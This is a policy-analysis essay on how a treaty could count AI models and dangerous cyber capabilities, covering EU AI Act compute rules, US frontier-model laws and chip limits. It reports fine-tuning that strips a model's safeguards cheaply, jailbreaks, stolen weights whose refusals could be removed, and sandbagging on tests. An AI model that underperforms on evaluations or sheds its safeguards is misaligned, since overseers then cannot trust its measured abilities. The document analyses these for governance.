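States can agree on difficult definitions when they want to. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including the United States and Russia, agreed on a definition of intrusion software, although this was fairly easy to accept because it didn't limit any government's own arsenal. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention solved a similar dual-use problem, but they needed many years. The memory of gas attacks also motivated them, and Burgers and Robinson point out that cyber weapons have caused no comparable public trauma.

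This evidence favours the view that states are unwilling, but their unwillingness is partly tied to the problem of counting. The expert who expected rivals to sign a treaty and cheat was describing a political obstacle, but that fear is reasonable partly because nobody can check how many weapons a rival has. If cyber weapons were as visible as missile silos, governments might be more willing to limit them. The interviews can't separate these causes, because a passage about fear of cheating could be classed as either political will or verification.

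If a devastating attack changed governments' minds, as some of the interviewed experts thought it might, negotiators could settle which payloads count by drawing an arbitrary line. They could, for example, cover only payloads that can shut down a power grid, and could probably agree on that within a few years. But each government would still have to convince the others that it had declared all its payloads and kept no hidden copies, and a precise definition wouldn't help it do so.

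The wording of a definition seems to explain fairly little of states' failure to agree on a unit. The lack of a unit that outsiders can check explains more, and it would remain a problem even if relations between the major powers improved. Governments have made so little effort to solve it partly because they value espionage. A method that let a rival count a state's exploits would threaten the secrecy that makes them useful.

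## What counts as one AI model

An agreement that allowed each country ten powerful AI models would need its own rule for what counts as one, because companies choose model names for marketing. A company can build five products on one trained model, or replace the model behind a product and keep the old name. This problem remains even though companies usually want people to know about the models they train, which makes models look easier to count than exploits.

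A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with instructions for calculating with them. Training adjusts these numbers, and most of it has traditionally taken place in a long first stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, usually with much less training, to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. Anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as any other software.

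### The missing definition of a model

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for an accepted definition. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", counting a few twice. Many of the 43 describe a model only as part of a system, or define a special type, such as a general-purpose model, without defining "model" first.

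Most official definitions of an AI model go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a representation of the world that a program can use to predict the effects of its actions. The OECD broadened this meaning as the technology changed, and its 2024 explanation describes a model in five ways. Sun and colleagues think "representation" no longer fits. Fine-tuning makes a language model a less accurate representation of its training text, since the model then produces less offensive language than that text contains, but nobody considers it less of a model.

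They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the exact specification of how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. They then sort the parts of a typical chatbot:

| Part | What it is | In the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | Yes |
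| Adapter | A small set of extra trained numbers attached to a fixed base model | Yes |
| User's prompt | The text someone types in | No |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the operator | No |
| Document store | Files the system searches for relevant text | No |
| Filter | A check on what goes in or comes out | Sometimes, if trained |

They treat filters inconsistently. They allow that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but when they discuss European law they treat filters as parts of the system. They could resolve this with another of their rules, which counts several trained parts as one model if the parts work together to produce a single result and can't produce it separately. A "mixture of experts", which routes each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, is therefore one model. A trained filter can work alone, so it seems better to count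 it as a separate, small model.

The definition mostly settles whether something is part of a model, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not resolve when a change creates a new model. Suppose a company has one base model and 50 adapters, each of which changes how the base model behaves. Every adapter is part of a model, but the company could report either one model with 50 settings or 50 models that share nearly all their weights.

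Sun and colleagues discuss two ways to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Pacchiardi and others propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, or estimating the change from something easier to measure. Hacker and Holweg propose sorting modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones. Sun and colleagues object that the second approach still leaves it uncertain which modifications are substantial.

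### The European Union's rule

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one AI model, but the European Union's AI Act already gives legal duties to whoever provides a "general-purpose AI model". Every provider has to document its models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce dangers to society. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) put the number of companies with models above that threshold at 11 worldwide.

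The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply these terms. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission makes exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech.

The Commission's guidelines have one rule for deciding whether a model is still the same model after its original developer changes it, and another for changes by anyone else. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the developer, or someone acting for it, later does to the model is part of that same life, before or after release. The Commission says it interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as compressing a model or merging its weights with another's make it hard to draw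 a clear boundary.

If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because larger models need more compute to learn the same amount of additional data, so a fixed threshold would have treated changes to large models more strictly than equivalent changes to small ones.

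The guidelines call the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", which leaves room for exceptions in both directions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, describing passing one third as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the 18 July 2025 version. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

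### A worked example

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of an ordinary ("dense") language model. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 50 trillion tokens therefore uses:

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One third of that is 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company would have to train the model on about 17 trillion more tokens to pass the line. The original developer could train it on ten times that many and would still have one model.

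The European Commission had considered a stricter rule for developers. Under its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a developer's own modifications could also create a "distinct model", while smaller changes produced only a new "model version". The draft applied the same fixed compute thresholds to developers and outsiders, each a third of the level at which a set of duties began. The thresholds were about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, confirms that the compute test now applies only to outsiders.

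The table applies both versions to the example.

| Further training of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds 2 × 10²⁴ | New for the general duties only | Same model |
| Developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ | New model | Same model |
| Outsider adds 2 × 10²⁴ | New for the general duties only | Not a new model |
| Outsider adds 5 × 10²⁴ | New model | Depends on what the outsider knows |
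| Outsider adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ | New model | New model |

The fourth row depends on what the outsider knows because developers often keep their training compute secret. If the outsider doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same work can therefore create a new model if the developer keeps its figure secret, but not if the developer publishes it.

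Even a published figure may be imprecise, since the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. If the reported total is 3 × 10²⁵, the true total could be from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, and one third of it from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. That error is tolerable for deciding who writes the documentation, but under a treaty with a limit of ten models, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a country had ten or eleven.

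The July guidelines also dropped a useful safeguard from the draft. Suppose an outsider adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. The total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, although the addition is slightly less than a third of the original. The draft would have presumed that the outsider was the provider of a systemic-risk model. The one-third criterion in the July guidelines suggests that the outsider is not, although officials could still decide otherwise after looking at the case.

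Successive changes cause a similar problem. If one company adds 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model in the example and another adds 9 × 10²⁴ to the result, neither addition exceeds one third of the original compute, but together they equal 60 percent of it. The guidelines have no rule for adding up such steps. Similarity thresholds for malware have the same weakness.

The lifecycle rule makes sense for the AI Act, since a developer's duties continue for as long as it works on the model. Under a limit on the number of models, the rule would encourage developers to put all their additional compute into an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one. They may already have a smaller incentive to do this, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the guidelines extend this treatment to their entire lifecycle. Clifford Chance (2025), another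 law firm, thought the guidelines didn't fully resolve whether later modifications could end it.

### Cheap changes, distillation and compression

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification matters. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A model that agrees to help with an attack is much more dangerous than one that refuses, but a rule based on compute would almost certainly count them as the same model.

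By the same formula, fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the one-third threshold. Officials could still find such a change significant, because they assess each modification case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But then the threshold would no longer determine the count, and two governments could disagree about what "significant" means.

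It may also be unclear who made the change. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI kept control of the weights. The Commission considers this control an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The fine-tuning might therefore count as the work of OpenAI, the original developer, in which case no amount of it would create a new model.

*Distillation* produces the opposite problem, a new set of weights with abilities inherited from an old one. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the model in the example generates 10 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher's text is not public, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate it, roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It does not count the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher. The student's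 total is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold, regardless of how much of the teacher's ability it has acquired.

It is harder to tell whether the student is a separate model. A student that another company trained from scratch contains none of the teacher's weights, so it is hard to call it a modified copy. If the teacher's own developer trained the student, the guidelines could support either answer. They list distillation among the ways a provider may develop a model, which suggests that the teacher and student share a single lifecycle. But the student may also have had its own large pre-training run, which suggests a new lifecycle.

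If a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, the Commission requires it to count the compute used to train both. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, even though averaging takes almost no compute. This rule protects against evasion better than the distillation rule does, but a developer could still stay below the threshold by distilling instead.

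Compressed copies are the easiest case. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed file has a different hash, but it usually behaves much like the original, and compression takes little or no training. The EU rule sensibly counts the two as one model. It also counts a model once whether it runs on ten computers or ten thousand, so the total doesn't measure how much work the copies can do.

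### One product with two models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers saw one product with one name. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the product is a system that contains at least two models, because the weaker one can answer by itself. If the safeguards include a trained classifier that decides where to send each request, that classifier may count as a third.

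The count could be different under the EU rule. Two models would count as one if Anthropic had developed both from the same pre-training run, however much they differed in ability, and as two if each had its own run. Someone who only uses the product can't tell whether the models share a run.

Companies' own documents don't settle what the unit is either. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although it also covers the product's safety filters. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that providers state in their documentation where each model begins and ends. That would help a regulator determine who is responsible for what, but under a numerical limit it would let each country draw its own boundaries.

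### American definitions of a frontier model

American lawmakers have mostly tried to define which models are powerful enough to regulate. These are often called "frontier models", and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several attempts to define them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

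Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. This performance test would have covered efficient models that needed less compute. After industry objected, legislators replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, the final version would probably have covered fewer and fewer models at a given level of compute.

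Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The table shows how the texts treat models made from other models.

| Text | Basic threshold | Models made from other models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Covered if fine-tuning a covered model takes at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs over $10 million |
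| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The total includes the original training and later modifications |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Covered if distilled from a frontier model at a cost of over $5 million |

The 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the example is below all three basic thresholds but well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A treaty would therefore count it as a model if it used the European number but not if it used the American one.

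SB 1047 came closest to an identity rule. It had a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, like the Commission's draft, and its definition made no exception for the original developer. The RAISE Act, as passed, covered distillation, which the EU's compute rules largely don't. SB 53 adds up compute across stages of training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training up. But this doesn't determine how many models there are. Under a literal reading, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is still over the threshold after a tiny fine-tune, so both versions qualify, and the definition doesn't specify whether they are one frontier model or two. The law can work despite this ambiguity because it regulates developers and doesn't limit how many models each may have.

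### Counting chips and compute instead

Some proposed international agreements limit what goes into training AI models instead of counting the models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Their agreement would also require countries to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

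Chips do well on the identity and stability tests because, like missiles, they are physical objects that can carry serial numbers. A chip also remains the same chip when its owner changes the software. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Chips differ in power, but negotiators could convert them to a common measure such as H100 equivalents, much as the Washington treaty used tonnage.

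Training compute is less tangible than a chip, but it can be added up without deciding where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines' second formula calculates it from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's figures for an H100 are a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 70 days to train the model in the example.

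By the same formula, 10,000 H100s running nonstop at that peak speed can perform no more than about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. An inspector who had counted the chips would know this limit without seeing any of the models, but not whether the operations went into ten models like the one in the example or a single model ten times as large. SALT I similarly limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads.

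A limit on each training run is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a run leaves no visible trace afterward. To solve this, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on and that developers keep records of their training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records. They would need to know where the chips are, so the method would also require monitoring chip production and sales.

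Limits on individual runs also bring back part of the identity question. A developer could stop a long run halfway, save the weights and call the second half a new run. Scher and colleagues' lower limit for further training makes this less useful, but inspectors would still have to determine which weights each run started from.

The main weakness of both units is that they only approximate what people are worried about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better training methods let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models each year. Chips are also dual use, since the same data centre can train a model and later be used to answer customers' questions. A state that steals or downloads a finished model gets its capabilities without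 training it.

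## What counts as one dangerous capability

Because training compute is only a proxy for danger, an agreement could try to limit what models can do. In a June policy proposal for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules for large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

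A treaty might allow each country three models with a dangerous capability, or ban any model with more than one such capability. The second rule especially needs a way to decide whether a model has one dangerous capability or several.

Negotiators could borrow the capability thresholds that AI companies have written. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for severe AI risks by December 2025. The companies wrote these policies to decide when to protect a model more carefully, not to set quotas.

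### How developers divide cyber ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats cybersecurity as one of three categories of dangerous capability, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. The category has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach each level in two ways.

A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks against fairly well-protected targets or by automating the "discovery and exploitation" of flaws that would be useful in a real operation. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

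One category therefore contains four conditions. A model that writes excellent exploits but can't run an operation could be rated High, and so could a model with the opposite strengths. Counting High models would give the two equal weight.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Like the EU code, the framework treats cyber offence as a single risk, with finding flaws, writing exploits and scaling attacks as examples. It divides the risk into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical conditions almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High, but the model must give a substantial boost to "small organizations". If that wording is read literally, a model that helped only a large intelligence service could be High without being Tier 2, so even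 one company's two documents might give different totals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which covers cyber offence. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and one automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate compliance framework. A count of dangerous capabilities based only on the main policy would therefore omit cyber, even though Anthropic has restricted a model because of its hacking ability.

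Anthropic draws much finer distinctions when it decides which cyber requests its Claude Fable 5 model should refuse, sorting them into four categories from prohibited to benign. Writing exploits is "high-risk dual use". Finding a flaw is also high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, but low-risk if they could. Anthropic therefore separates two activities that OpenAI combines in one condition, "discovery and exploitation", and then divides discovery again. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic is sorting requests and OpenAI is rating models, but a treaty would have to choose one of these divisions.

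Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyber as a single risk area, one of three kinds of misuse. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the April 2026 edition merged two other risk areas, misalignment and machine learning research. If a treaty had counted risk areas, the merger would have lowered the total by one, even if no model had changed.

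Anthropic's thresholds have changed in the same way. In March 2025 it split automated AI research into two thresholds, and by July 2026 it had a single threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways. Explaining an earlier change, the company wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That seems right, and it makes them hard to count.

### Harm, task or score

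Some rules count types of harm, and Anthropic's policy proposal lists four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research. Governments could probably agree on such a short list, but each entry is broad. A model that helps a teenager deface a website and one that can shut down a power grid both have some offensive cyber ability. People also interpret the labels differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the cyber entry as "large-scale cyber vulnerability discovery", which would leave out writing exploits and carrying out attacks.

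A rule could instead count tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in a browser or taking over a company's network. Tasks are easier to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't. But they can always be divided further. Breaking into a phone could count as one task, or as three if finding the flaw, exploiting it and escaping the sandbox are counted separately.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers one way to choose among them. It advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. This is good advice for a company, but bottlenecks differ between attackers. A criminal gang may have nobody who can write a browser exploit, while an intelligence agency may have thirty such people and be short of time. An AI that can write browser exploits would therefore be dangerous in the gang's hands but only a convenience to the agency.

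The third option is to count scores above a cut-off, which at least produces a number. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test results that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to break into practice systems and retrieve hidden text, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). With a cut-off of 50 percent, OpenAI's count of dangerous models would have risen from zero to one within three months.

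Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The test therefore can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model's training data might have included test material. It built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A treaty would also need new tests regularly, and each one could change which models exceeded the treaty's threshold.

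A group of OpenAI's leaders weighs all the evidence, not just test scores, and makes a recommendation. This is sensible when tests are so imperfect, but a rival government would have little reason to accept the judgment of another country's company.

### The same model with a larger budget

Suppose a model succeeds at a hard exploit-writing task in 5 percent of attempts, and a treaty counts any model that succeeds at least 75 percent of the time. With one attempt, the model is far below the threshold. If its owner runs it *n* times and keeps whatever works, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, assuming the attempts are independent.

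| Attempts allowed | Chance of success | Over the 75 percent line? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | No |
| 10 | 40% | No |
| 28 | 76% | Yes |
| 50 | 92% | Yes |

The weights are identical in every row. Extra attempts usually help less than the rows show, because real attempts aren't fully independent and a model may fail for the same reason each time. They still help a good deal with exploits, because the model's owner can run each one to see whether it works. Any cut-off would therefore have to specify a number of attempts, and an attacker could make more.

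Tools have a similar effect. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and divide up work. OpenAI tests its models with the best scaffolds available and still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may build a better scaffold later. The Critical threshold describes a system rather than a model alone, since it refers to a "tool-augmented" model. A model that tests below the threshold during an inspection could therefore cross it a month later if someone publishes a better scaffold.

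On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't show that the model was under it. That is prudent when the consequence is stronger safeguards, but under a quota, a country with uncertain test results would insist on proof, while its rivals would want to count every doubtful case.

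### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability, and gave access only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic reported that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, and that it also combined several flaws into exploit chains. The Next Web reports that the model found thousands of high-severity flaws.

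The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. A single score would have hidden the difference between these abilities. Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the testers couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Under OpenAI's wording, Anthropic's zero-day results bear on one Critical condition, but AISI's tests did not settle the other.

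In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the practical gain in finding flaws. Published vulnerabilities rose after Project Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search. A company that spends ten times as much will probably find more flaws even with an older model. A fair comparison would give the older and newer models the same budget and the same software to search. Few of the project's findings have reached the CVE catalogue so far, which makes the practical gain even harder to judge.

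There is a reasonable case for counting finding flaws and exploiting them as one capability. A zero-day attack requires both, and both depend on understanding how code fails. They are also hard to separate in a test. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to write exploits on the 20 recent V8 flaws, the model found two unknown flaws and used them in a chain.

The case for counting flaw finding and exploit writing as two capabilities seems stronger, because each is useful without the other. A defender who finds a flaw can repair it without writing an exploit. An attacker can learn of a flaw from a public report, or work it out from a patch, and then needs only the exploit. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit writing in Fable 5 while allowing much ordinary flaw finding. A treaty that combined the two abilities would also have needed a single verdict to cover Epoch AI's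 results, which were clear for one ability and unclear for the other.

The count doesn't naturally stop at two capabilities either. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* lists automated attack as a separate advance, alongside finding flaws and writing exploits.

| What a rule might count | Total for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Cyber thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
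| Types of harm | 1 |
| Abilities that Epoch AI judged separately | 2 |
| Advances that IAPS lists | 3 |
| High-severity flaws the model found | Thousands |

### Exploits made on demand

The last row of that table involves both counting problems. A ceiling on stored exploits is based on the assumption that a state has to store them, as it stores missiles, because making new ones is slow. A model that writes exploits quickly weakens that assumption.

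Suppose State A has 100 secret exploits and no quick way to make more. State B has none, but it has an AI model and enough computing power to produce five working exploits a week. On the day of the count, State A reports 100 and State B reports zero. Twenty weeks later, State B could have made 100 of its own.

Patches widen the gap. If an exploit works for 40 weeks on average before the software's maker fixes the flaw, State A's collection gradually becomes useless. By producing five a week, State B could keep about 200 usable exploits (5 × 40) indefinitely. It could also keep none, which would comply with any ceiling, and start production when a crisis begins.

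The production rate is invented, but Astra's results make the scenario plausible. In expert-led tests, Astra built an exploit chain that took over a well-protected browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can do such things across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given "the right tools and access".

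Defenders can use the same models, which may matter more than any treaty. If defenders found and fixed flaws four times as fast, the average exploit would last 10 weeks and State B could sustain only about 50 exploits. If they fixed flaws faster than programmers wrote new ones, State B would eventually run out of flaws to exploit. But a patch stops a particular exploit without affecting the model that produced it.

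It would make more sense to measure State B by its rate of production than by its stock. That rate depends on the model, the tools around it, the computing budget and the people who choose targets, so it isn't a property of any one object an inspector could tag.

Access also matters, because an approved tester and an ordinary subscriber can do different things with the same model. OpenAI's published test results for Astra come from a version for approved defensive users, while the ordinary version has more restrictions. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round those restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help. A state that stole the weights could try to remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

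### Cyber tools and AI under the five tests

| Test | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Defenders and attackers use the same exploits and the same models | Compute gives a rough first filter for models, and exploits have no equivalent |
| Identity | Anyone can copy or slightly edit the file | A capability isn't a file, so it has no hash to compare |
| Stability over time | Owners can change either one at any moment | Patches make exploits useless, while better tools make old models more capable |
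| Rough equivalence | One item may matter far more than another | An exploit's value depends on its target, and a model's also depends on budget and access |
| Checkability before use | Owners can hide copies | Inspectors can test a model without ruining it |

The stability test becomes harder if "dangerous" means "more capable than what everyone already has". Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, uses this relative standard. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model does the same thing as before.

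That is a sensible way to rank urgent problems, but under a quota, a state could take its own model off the list by publishing another that was just as capable. OpenAI avoids this in its biological threshold by comparing models with the tools that existed in 2021. With a fixed date, however, the list keeps growing until it includes models that no longer give anyone an advantage.

AI models have an advantage over exploits in the last test. If a state shows an inspector a secret exploit, the inspector learns the flaw and can have it fixed. A model still works after an inspection, and inspectors can bring their own practice targets, so the state doesn't have to reveal whom it plans to attack. AISI could test Mythos Preview without making it less useful to Anthropic.

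The result is still only a lower bound, and the model or its owner may lower the score. OpenAI tracks "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. A government could deliberately produce a low score by presenting a version it had trained to fail or by leaving out its best scaffold. Inspectors would need to confirm that the weights they were given were the ones the state used. Comparing hashes would show whether two declared copies were the same, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared copy.
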